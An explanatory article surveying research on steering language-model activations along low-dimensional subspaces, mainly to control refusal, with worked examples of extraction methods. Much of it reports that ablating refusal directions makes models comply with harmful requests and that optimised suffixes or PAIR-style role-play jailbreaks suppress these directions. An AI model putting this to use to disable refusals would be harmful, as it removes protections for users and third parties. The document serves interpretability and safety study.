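# Low-dimensional subspace steering of neural network activations for safety

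## Directions, subspaces and how steering changes a model

Low-dimensional subspace steering controls a language model by editing its internal state along a few chosen directions while it runs. The internal state is a list of numbers, several thousand in a typical model, and each direction is one way the list can vary. Ordinary activation steering may change the whole list, while subspace steering restricts the change to the chosen directions. Safety researchers use subspace steering to make a model refuse dangerous requests or answer more honestly, and to stop other edits from weakening the model's existing refusals.

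Steering is attractive because it usually takes less data than fine-tuning (further training on examples), leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds little computation at run time, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. Researchers also hope that steering along only a few directions will disrupt little else in the model. This may be true for a given model and behaviour, but using few directions does not guarantee it.

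### The residual stream

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token at each layer. That vector is the activation, and d is the hidden width: 768 in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

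h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector. The Attn terms are the outputs of attention, which carries information from one token to another, and the MLP terms come from small feed-forward networks that process each token separately.

This sum makes steering possible. An experimenter can add a vector to the stream at layer 13, for example, and later layers process it as if an earlier layer had written it. Elhage and colleagues observe that anything added to the stream stays there until a layer actively cancels it. However, the added vector has an effect only if it lies where later components read. A single attention head works in a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), one component can influence a later one precisely when the subspace it writes to aligns with the subspace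 the later one reads from.

No single entry of the activation vector has special status, because if we rotated the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may mix all 4,096 entries, rather than a single entry that means "refuse".

### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that moving the activation along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. The classic example comes from word vectors, where adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 11 new papers using the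 phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

Papers use the term "linear representation hypothesis" to mean different things, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle requires a plane, and adding the same vector cannot move both Monday to Tuesday and Thursday to Friday. This is one reason to consider subspaces as well as directions. The weak version, that some features are directions, is surely true but nearly impossible to refute, since any feature that is not a direction can be treated as an exception.

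Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and data behind each claim. The definition of the feature can change the result. In a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activation's entries) told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Likewise, "refusal is a direction" is shorthand for a claim about one model, at one layer, on one set of prompts.

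A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that later layers use it. Steering tests whether they do by changing the activation vector and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction can switch refusal on and off, but Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

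A model of width 4,096 presumably represents far more than 4,096 concepts, and that many directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how wide a model must be for its features to remain recoverable despite this overlap. They write an activation as a sum Σ zⱼaⱼ, where aⱼ is the vector for feature j and zⱼ is how strongly the feature is present, and they recover feature i by taking the inner product of the activation with a probe vector bᵢ. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but roughly with the square of the number present at once. A model can therefore represent an enormous number of concepts, provided that any given text involves few of them.

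Steering one feature can interfere with others. Their formula implies that adding c units of aⱼ shifts the reading of feature i by c⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. The overlap ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ may be tiny for any one pair, but the person steering chooses c, and a large enough c makes the shift large too. This is the simplest reason I can think of to expect side effects from an edit along even one direction.

 

### From contrastive pairs to a steering vector

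To find a direction, researchers run the model on contrastive pairs, inputs that match except in the behaviour of interest. They record the activation for each input at the same layer, subtract within each pair and average over the n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

The average difference between paired activations equals the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones, so this method is usually called difference in means. Subtraction cancels features shared by both members of a pair, and random variation between pairs averages out. All systematic differences remain, including unintended ones. For example, the harmful and harmless requests that are the standard pairs for finding a refusal direction differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model refuses them.

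In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors by running a separate optimisation for each one. In August 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a subtraction in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", then added the scaled difference while the model continued some other text. In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues extended the idea to honesty, power-seeking and other safety concerns in *Representation Engineering*, usually taking the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their mean. In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The 2024 conference version gives the first author's other surname, Rimsky, which later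 papers such as *Angular Steering* (2025) use when citing it.

Panickssery and colleagues built their pairs from multiple-choice questions, with the two texts in each pair differing only in the final "A" or "B". On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Adding the refusal vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. The sycophancy vector had little effect. Adding it should have made the model agree with the user more, but the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. The same method can therefore produce a vector that works well for one behaviour and hardly at all for another.

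### Subspaces and projections

A subspace of dimension k is the set of all vectors one can make by combining k independent directions. Write the directions as the rows of a matrix V with k rows and d columns, each row of length 1 and at right angles to the others. How to choose the rows, often by singular value decomposition, is a matter for later. Given V, the projector

P = VᵀV

splits any activation into two parts, h = Ph + (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix. Ph lies inside the subspace and (I − P)h is at right angles to it. If the rows are not orthonormal, the projector needs a correction factor, and Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, give that general form.

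Three operations do most of the work:

- **Addition:** h′ = h + Vᵀa, where a is a list of k coefficients, one for each direction.
- **Ablation:** h′ = (I − P)h, which deletes whatever the activation contains inside the subspace.
- **Projecting a signal:** h′ = h + Ps, where s is a steering vector from any source and only its part inside the subspace reaches the model.

An edit along one direction can change many entries of the activation vector, as ablation shows in a small example with d = 3 and k = 1. Let h = (5, 0, 1) and let the direction be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their inner product is 3, so Ph = 3v = (1.8, 2.4, 0), and ablation leaves h − Ph = (3.2, −2.4, 1). The first entry drops from 5 to 3.2, and the middle entry from 0 to −2.4.

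Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. Ablation removes each activation's component along the direction, so the size of the change varies. Wang and colleagues therefore use both, addition to test whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour and ablation to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

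Extra dimensions also affect addition and ablation differently. If a is the same for every input, Vᵀa is one fixed vector, so five-dimensional addition is the same as ordinary steering with a single vector. The other dimensions help only when a varies with the input, or while a researcher is searching the subspace for the best vector to add. Ablation with k = 5 removes more than ablation with k = 1, unless the activation has no component in the other four directions.

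Five directions span only 0.12% of the dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional activation space. A randomly oriented vector would have, on average, the same share of its squared length in that subspace, so ablation would barely change it. The method depends on activations being far from random. An edit within the subspace leaves everything outside it unchanged only at the layer where the edit is made. Later layers are nonlinear and can spread the change in any direction or rebuild a component that ablation removed.

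### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Researchers call three different things low-dimensional, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

One form of low-dimensional steering uses a signal, Vᵀa or Ps, that lies in a small subspace. The activation keeps all its d dimensions.

A low-dimensional subspace can also be one that a method removes from a vector. When the vector is an activation, this is called ablation, and removing five of 4,096 dimensions leaves 4,091. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, subtract the refusal direction from a steering vector before adding it to the model, but do not remove that direction from the model's own activations. Only the correction is low-dimensional, because the resulting steering vector can still point in almost any direction.

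In the remaining meaning, the activations themselves are compressed, so the model keeps Ph and loses (I − P)h. Ablation does the reverse and removes Ph. Five dimensions would leave a model almost nothing to compute with, so compression needs a much larger k, and how much larger depends on how much of its width the model uses. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that layers eight to eleven of a model of width 768 together occupy about 183 dimensions. Five directions would be 0.65% of that model's width but 2.7% of the space those layers occupy, which suggests that the 0.12% figure for larger models somewhat understates the share of the space they use.

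### Measuring whether steering made a model safer

A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asks. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer anyway. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks, which researchers usually measure with capability benchmarks.

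A useless or dangerous model can score perfectly on any two of these measures. A model that refuses whenever a request looks remotely sensitive can have an attack success rate of zero and full marks on a mathematics benchmark, while refusing many innocent questions. One that produces only gibberish never gives a harmful answer and never refuses. One that complies with every request keeps its utility and has no false refusals.

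The trade-off also appears in practice. Li and colleagues steered models with vectors for traits not explicitly connected with refusal. In the Qwen models, strengthening a self-awareness vector reduced false refusals but made jailbreaks succeed more often. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights increased false refusals and made jailbreaks succeed less often, so it would look like a safety intervention if only attack success were measured.

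Utility is the hardest of the three to measure. Panickssery and colleagues found no significant loss on a sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, but larger multipliers visibly degraded the model's open-ended answers, so they limited the range. Turner and colleagues cut the toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. To account for such losses, Wang and colleagues count a steered response as a success only if it is also coherent. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, found that stronger steering also made a model's responses more alike, a loss that cannot be detected by scoring each answer separately, even for coherence.

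## Extracting a safety subspace from activations

Averaging the differences between paired activations gives a single direction. To get k directions, researchers instead stack the n individual differences as the rows of an n × d matrix H and decompose it. Wang and colleagues, for example, reduce 200 differences to at most five directions.

### What the pairs contrast

Since subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sides of the pairs, the choice of pairs decides what the subspace means.

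Wang and colleagues build two kinds of refusal subspace. They build the first by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the second by contrasting a refusing answer with a compliant answer to the same harmless question. Unlike the prompts, the paired answers share a subject, but they differ in wording. After Wang and colleagues ablated the first subspace, the models still mostly refused harmless questions when instructed to refuse everything, so the two subspaces are not interchangeable, even though both could reasonably be labelled "refusal".

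Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) use both kinds of contrast in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. To make a model refuse, they combine 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusing and compliant answers ("Sorry I can't", "Sure! Let me"), which gives 10,000 pairs. To detect harmful requests, they compare 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories with randomly drawn harmless ones. Because the harmless prompts are drawn at random, the two sets also differ in many other ways, such as topic and phrasing.

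Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tries to remove those differences by matching each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. For example, a request for a strategy to hack into a government database is paired with a request for a strategy to secure one. A language model wrote the harmless versions, and the match is sometimes loose. Another pair matches a question about making a bomb with one about making a website. Winninger also balances the topics and spreads the 720 pairs across English, French, Chinese and Japanese.

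Linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 95% accuracy on a mostly English collection dominated by cybersecurity, but did far worse on the new multilingual pairs. Winninger concludes that refusal has a more complex geometry when the prompts are diverse. Some of the drop may come from faulty pairs or translations, since Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, also fell from 91% on the English pairs to about 82% on the multilingual ones. However, the probes scored well below 82% on the multilingual pairs.

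### Which activation to record

A 50-token prompt produces 50 activations at every layer, but the subtraction needs one. Most researchers use the last token's activation, because it can draw on the whole prompt through attention and the model is about to produce the first word of its reply. Zou and colleagues use the last token for concepts such as truthfulness, but they record every token of the response for behaviours such as honesty, because the model has to exercise the behaviour with each word it writes. Lee and colleagues average activations over the opening of the answer for their refusal vector and over the entire prompt for their harmfulness vector.

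The choice of token position also affects what the subspace represents. Wang and colleagues always use the last token, which comes before the reply for their harmful and harmless prompts but at the end of the reply for their paired answers. Their two subspaces therefore differ in when the activations were taken as well as in what was contrasted.

How well steering works also depends on the layer. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) found that steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model worked best in the residual stream around layer 13.

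### SVD, PCA and K-means

Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the matrix of differences as

H = USV

The rows of V are unit vectors v₁, v₂, … at right angles to each other. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and U gives how much of each direction appears in each pair. The first direction is the unit vector v that maximises Σ(Δhᵢ·v)², where Δhᵢ is the difference for pair i, so it captures as much of the differences' squared length as one direction can. The second does the same among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The first k rows span the subspace, and direction j accounts for a share sⱼ²/Σs² of the total squared length.

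Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean difference from every row and then does the same calculation. It finds the directions along which the differences vary from pair to pair, which may not include the direction they share.

K-means divides the differences into k groups, placing each in the group with the nearest average, and uses the k averages, or centroids, as directions. With k = 1, the centroid is the ordinary mean difference. Centroids are generally not at right angles to each other, so ablating them requires the corrected form of the projector. Increasing k can also change all the centroids, whereas SVD and PCA keep their existing directions and add new ones.

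Suppose that d = 3 and four pairs give these differences:

(4, 1, 0), (4, −1, 0), (4, 0, 1), (4, 0, −1)

All four pairs share the shift in the first entry, which we can call refusal. The other two entries vary from pair to pair, perhaps with the topic. The total squared length is 68, of which 64 lies along the first axis. The first SVD direction is therefore (1, 0, 0), which accounts for 64/68 = 94% of the squared length. K-means with k = 1 gives (4, 0, 0), which points the same way.

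PCA first subtracts the mean, (4, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). These points have no component on the first axis, which represents refusal, so PCA's top two directions span the plane of the second and third axes. Ablating that plane from an activation of (5, 2, 1) gives (5, 0, 0), which keeps all of the refusal and deletes everything else. Ablating SVD's first direction instead gives (0, 2, 1).

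K-means with k = 2 has a different problem. The best grouping puts (4, 1, 0) with (4, 0, 1), and the centroids are (4, ½, ½) and (4, −½, −½). As steering vectors these are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. But ablating the subspace they span also removes everything along (0, 1, 1), even though the centroids differ only slightly in that direction.

### Why PCA may have failed on Llama

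Wang and colleagues found that all three methods gave reliable control of safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B, but only K-means and SVD did so in Llama-3.1-8B. They note that PCA subtracts the mean and SVD does not, but they do not offer this as the reason for the difference. The example suggests that it could be, because centring may have removed most of the shift that the harmful prompts had in common on Llama.

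The centring explanation also fits Qwen, where PCA worked, if the strength of refusal varied more between pairs in that model. If the first entries in the example were 6, 6, 2, 2 instead of 4, 4, 4, 4, the mean would still be 4, but the centred differences would vary strongly along the first axis. PCA's first component would then be that axis, with 80% of the variance. Centring is only a plausible cause until someone tests it directly by measuring how much of the mean difference lies inside the PCA subspace in each model.

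Im and Li provide some support from other data. They note that if every pair has exactly the same difference, PCA of the differences cannot identify a direction, because the differences have no variance. They also prove that adding the mean difference to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This is a standard property of means and does not by itself show that the mean difference is the best vector for changing behaviour.

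Im and Li's experiments did favour the mean difference, though. Adding the mean-difference vector for refusal gave the refusing answer an average probability of 88%, and subtracting it gave 23%. The PCA vector had almost no effect, with 64% when added and 63% when subtracted. But Im and Li scaled the PCA vector to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 3, while they left the mean difference at its original length. The PCA vector may therefore have been too short as well as pointing in the wrong direction. Their plot for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) suggests that direction was at least part of the problem, since the positive and negative examples differed in a direction nearly at right angles to the PCA vector.

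Other researchers use PCA in ways that avoid the problem:

- Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference first. In the example this gives (4, 1, 0), (−4, 1, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (−4, 0, 1). The mean is now only (0, ½, ½), and PCA puts 97% of the variance on the first axis.
- *EasySteer* (2025), which presents a steering framework, includes a version that centres each pair on its own midpoint. The two activations become half the difference and minus half the difference, so the result is the same as SVD of the differences.
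- Lee and colleagues pool the positive and negative activations and subtract their joint mean. This keeps the contrast, although variation in subject matter could still outweigh it.
- *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) keeps the mean difference as a separate term and uses PCA only for the variation around it.

SVD can miss the shared direction too. According to *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023), the first singular vector follows the mean only under restricted conditions, contrary to common belief. If the shared shift in the example were 0.5 instead of 4, the first axis would account for 1 of the 5 units of squared length, and SVD would rank it last.

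Neither SVD nor PCA determines the sign of a direction, because v and −v fit equally well. The sign doesn't affect ablation, but adding a vector with the wrong sign would weaken refusal. *EasySteer* therefore projects the positive and negative examples onto v and flips v if the negative examples score higher on average.

### Training a refusal cone

All the methods so far choose directions from activations alone, and researchers find out afterwards whether they affect behaviour. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead train the directions on the behaviour itself. They require two things of a refusal direction r. Adding more of it should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and ablating it should stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They express these requirements as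 a loss to minimise:

L = λ₁L_ablation + λ₂L_addition + λ₃L_retain

The ablation term is small when the model, with r removed, gives a compliant reply to a harmful prompt. The addition term is small when the model, with r added, refuses a harmless prompt. The retain term compares the model's outputs on harmless prompts with and without the ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The λs set the weight of each term. Gradient descent starts from a random r, updates only r and not the model's weights, and rescales r to length 1 after each step.

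The retain term appears to make the direction more precise. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without ablation, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction ablated, and 56.7 with the trained direction ablated.

To find several directions, Wollschläger and colleagues train N vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other and require every direction in the cone between them to work:

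{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and not all zero}

These λs are coefficients, unrelated to the weights in the loss. Each step computes the loss on random unit vectors drawn from the cone and on the bᵢ, which lie at the cone's edges and tend to fail first. After the update, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, a standard procedure, makes the bᵢ perpendicular again.

The coefficients cannot be negative because adding −b₁ would work against refusal. A cone therefore covers only a quarter of the directions in a two-dimensional subspace and one thirty-second in a five-dimensional one. Wollschläger and colleagues test a cone by ablating one sampled direction at a time, so finding a five-dimensional cone does not show that a model needs a five-dimensional ablation.

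Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore added a loss term that penalises this effect, and call directions that pass this stricter test representationally independent. They train every direction towards the same target replies, which they generate by steering the model with the difference-in-means direction, so the search may overlook refusal mechanisms that lead to different replies.

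### Recursive Feature Machines

Training a cone requires many forward and backward passes through the language model. Winninger's alternative uses activations recorded once, which cuts the time from hours to seconds on a laptop. It adapts the Recursive Feature Machine, which *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) had used to detect and steer concepts.

The method trains a small nonlinear classifier to tell harmful prompts (label 1) from harmless ones (label 0), then asks which directions most affect the classifier's output. The classifier compares a new activation with the training activations using a kernel, a function that measures similarity:

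K_M(u, v) = exp(−√((u − v)ᵀM(u − v)) / L)

L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. M is a d-by-d matrix that determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. If M is the identity matrix, every direction counts equally.

Each round has two steps. First, kernel ridge regression fits a predictor f(x) = Σαᵢ K_M(xᵢ, x), choosing the coefficients αᵢ to match the labels while a small penalty keeps them from growing too large. Second, the algorithm computes the gradient of f at each training activation, which shows the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. It combines the gradients into the average gradient outer product:

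M_new = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The new M gives more weight to directions that changed the prediction, and the next round uses it to fit a new predictor. Winninger often used six rounds. The top k eigenvectors of the final M span the subspace.

Averaging the outer products of gradients keeps opposite gradients from canceling. Suppose the gradient is (0, 1) at one activation and (0, −1) at another. The average gradient is zero, which would suggest that the second axis is irrelevant, but the two outer products are identical, so their average keeps the second axis at full weight.

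Beaglehole and colleagues begin with M equal to the identity. Winninger found that the algorithm could then miss the main direction in the early rounds, so he first trains a linear probe with weights w and starts from

M₀ = βwwᵀ + (1 − β)Σ₁₀

where Σ₁₀ is the covariance matrix of the activations, cut down to its ten largest components, and β balances the two parts. The probe alone would not work. With M = wwᵀ, distance depends only on position along w, so every gradient is a multiple of w and the algorithm can never find a second direction. Winninger also blends each new M with the previous one to keep the process stable. He compared starting points only on four layers of Qwen 3 8B and does not claim that this one is the best.

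The labels record whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model refused it, so the classifier learns harmfulness, and only the later steering tests concern refusal. When Winninger ablates five directions, he removes less than a full projection would, because he scales how much of each direction he removes by its eigenvalue relative to the largest. For example, a direction with a fifth of the top eigenvalue loses only a fifth of its component.

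The nonlinear classifier is not always more accurate than a linear one. Beaglehole and colleagues used the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B to detect hallucinations. On one benchmark, a Recursive Feature Machine reached 91.6% accuracy and logistic regression reached 92.8%. On a more general version of the task, the Recursive Feature Machine reached 82.0% and logistic regression 71.0%.

### Signals that linear differences miss

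A mean difference cannot distinguish two groups of activations that have the same average but different spreads. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, argue that such differences should be common when a model packs many features into few dimensions. Unlike subspace steering, their method, HiDRA, maps the activation into a larger space, often of 8,192 dimensions, and steers it there.

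HiDRA multiplies the activation x by a fixed random matrix A and applies LeakyReLU, a function σ that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones by a constant factor. It takes the difference in means d in this larger space, adds a multiple α of it and maps the result back:

x ← A⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Ax) + αd)

where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which undoes the multiplication.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can reveal a hidden signal. Suppose the target activations are 3 and −3 and the others are 1 and −1, so both groups average zero. If we replace each x with the pair (x, −x) and halve any negative entry, the target group averages (0.75, 0.75) and the other group averages (0.25, 0.25). The averages now differ by (0.5, 0.5).

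Detecting the difference does not guarantee that HiDRA can steer with it. For example, x = 1 becomes (1, −0.5). Adding the difference gives (1.5, 0), which maps back to 0.75. This is closer to zero, although the target activations lie further out. Real activations usually differ in their means as well, so HiDRA may still move them the right way overall. But Pham and colleagues' theorem concerns how well the larger space separates the groups, and its lower bound is informative only when the difference in spread is large compared with the difference in means. Refusal has a strong mean difference, so the bound may not be informative for it.

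A Recursive Feature Machine could also find the direction in this example, since gradients of opposite sign do not cancel. Adding a fixed amount along that direction would still fail, because 1 has to go up and −1 has to go down. Ablation would set all four activations to zero and erase the distinction. Winninger's results show a similar pattern. Ablating further eigenvectors weakened refusal in Qwen 3 8B, but adding any but the first rarely made the model refuse and sometimes produced nonsense. He does not settle on a cause, but mentions an implementation mistake as one possibility.

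HiDRA's measured gains are modest on truthfulness and larger on multiple-choice tests. Steering raised Llama-3-8B's score for answers both true and informative from 34.9% to 37.1% with an ordinary mean-based method and to 39.1% with HiDRA. The test used part of an 81-question sample, so a gap of two points is about one question. On 50 multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, Gemma 2 9B gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.53 without steering, 0.35 with the mean-difference vector subtracted and 0.27 with HiDRA. HiDRA suppressed all six behaviours tested more strongly than the mean-difference vector did. But HiDRA no longer steers within a fixed subspace, because LeakyReLU treats positive and negative entries differently. The same d therefore produces a different change in the residual stream for different activations, and nothing confines those changes to a few directions.

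## How many dimensions refusal needs

The extraction methods return as many directions as a researcher asks for, so they cannot be used to determine how many refusal needs. Researchers instead ablate one direction, then two, then three, and look for the point where ablating more makes no difference. Their estimates range from one to more than five. Some of this variation is real disagreement about models, but much of it comes from researchers counting different things.

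### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating this direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Benchmark scores barely changed, except on TruthfulQA.

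Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) repeated the ablation on Llama-3.1-8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and it still answered every harmless request. One direction therefore accounts for most, but not all, of this model's refusals.

The experiment shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but leaves open whether other directions could also control it. Much of the later work that seems to contradict Arditi and colleagues is about those other directions.

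### Many directions that each work

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone got worse as the cone gained dimensions, and did so faster in small models than in large ones. They suggest that a wider residual stream has more room for distinct refusal directions. The stream is 5,120 numbers wide in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion version. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

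They also found several representationally independent directions (ones that stay as strong when another is ablated), although each new one controlled refusal less well than the last. Text suffixes optimised to suppress the first direction got past Gemma's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it did, so prompts can suppress these directions too. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together got past refusals more effectively with each direction added.

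Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. That may be right, but a model with only one mechanism could give similar results. Suppose later layers determine refusal from the activation's component along a single direction w, and the model refuses whenever that component is above 60% of its usual value for a harmful request. Let w = (b₁ + b₂)/√2, where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, and let the activation lie along w. Ablating b₁ halves the component along w, which is enough to stop the refusal. Ablating b₂ or any direction between b₁ and b₂ also stops it, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone even though refusal depends only on the component along w.

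With N perpendicular directions instead of two, ablating one removes only 1/N of the component. Ablating a single edge of the cone therefore has less effect as N grows, and ablating several edges together works better than ablating one, as in the experiments. This is also compatible with independence, because removing b₁ doesn't change the activation's component along b₂.

Under either account, a single direction can be enough to stop refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the independent directions outperformed the ordinary difference-in-means direction only when four were used together.

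### What safety training adds

Another way to count is to look at what changes inside a model when it learns to refuse. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which cut the average harmfulness score of its answers from 0.65 to 0.05. They fitted a linear map from each activation x before training to the activation after it:

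x_after ≈ Wx + b

The matrix W − I describes how the shift depends on x. Its singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the total squared singular values. With supervised fine-tuning, this number was one throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer.

The largest component predicted refusal well in the later layers. Removing it at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. The smaller components responded to the style of a jailbreak more than to its harmfulness. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. A third responded when a prompt set an imaginary scene and told the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help", a pattern typical of PAIR, an automated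 jailbreak method. After Pan and colleagues removed the third component, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other kinds of attack.

These smaller directions seem to affect refusal through the dominant one. Suppressing most of them changed the activation's component along the dominant direction and lowered the refusal rate, even though the intervention did not target that direction. This suggests that one direction represents the decision to refuse, and others help determine which prompts trigger it.

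However, the method detects only what the extra training changed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already refuse plainly harmful requests, and Pan and colleagues note that the method may miss features the model already had, such as recognising toxic content. Their count of dimensions therefore covers what the model learned about jailbreaks and may not apply to refusal as a whole.

### Different kinds of refusal

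Models also refuse harmless requests, for example when a request is too vague or requires an ability the model lacks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error cannot explain these low similarities, because directions computed from different prompts of the same type had a similarity of about 0.95 or more.

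Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. By design, the unsteered models refused half of the harmful test prompts and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90%. They describe this as a shared one-dimensional control knob that changes how often the model refuses, while the choice of direction affects how it words the refusal.

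This comparison can show little difference between directions because the steered model refuses nearly everything. Weaker steering of Llama suggests that the directions do differ. The direction for help with crimes raised refusal of harmful prompts from 44% to 60%, and of harmless prompts from 26% to 31%. The direction for questions with no determinate answer did clearly worse, raising refusal of harmful prompts only to 49% and of harmless prompts to 34%. The accuracy figures in the same table do not match these refusal rates, which is a reason for some caution, but "nearly identical" seems too strong.

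The directions' effects differed much more under ablation. On a pool of prompts covering all 11 types, ablating a direction computed from a single type removed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma, at most 39% in Llama, and between 1% and 74% in Qwen. But ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all the types removed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

Ablating a mixture of directions can succeed where ablating each one alone fails. Suppose half of each type's direction, measured by squared length, is shared by all the types, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to what Joad and colleagues measured. Ablating one of them removes only half of the shared component. Averaging all 11 largely cancels the separate parts, so ablating the average removes 92% of the shared component, even though the 11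 directions span 11 dimensions.

They also found that ablating a direction from safety prompts almost eliminated refusals of those prompts but left a refusal rate of roughly 30–50% on the other types. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled figures, in which ablating the main safety direction removed only 2% of Gemma's refusals, even though the mixed pool also contained safety prompts.

False refusals may also depend on different directions from correct ones. Maskey and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The average direction for false refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests, and the false-refusal direction varied from task to task. Ablating the harmful-request direction removed more of the correct refusals than of the false ones, so it is a poor way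 to reduce false refusals.

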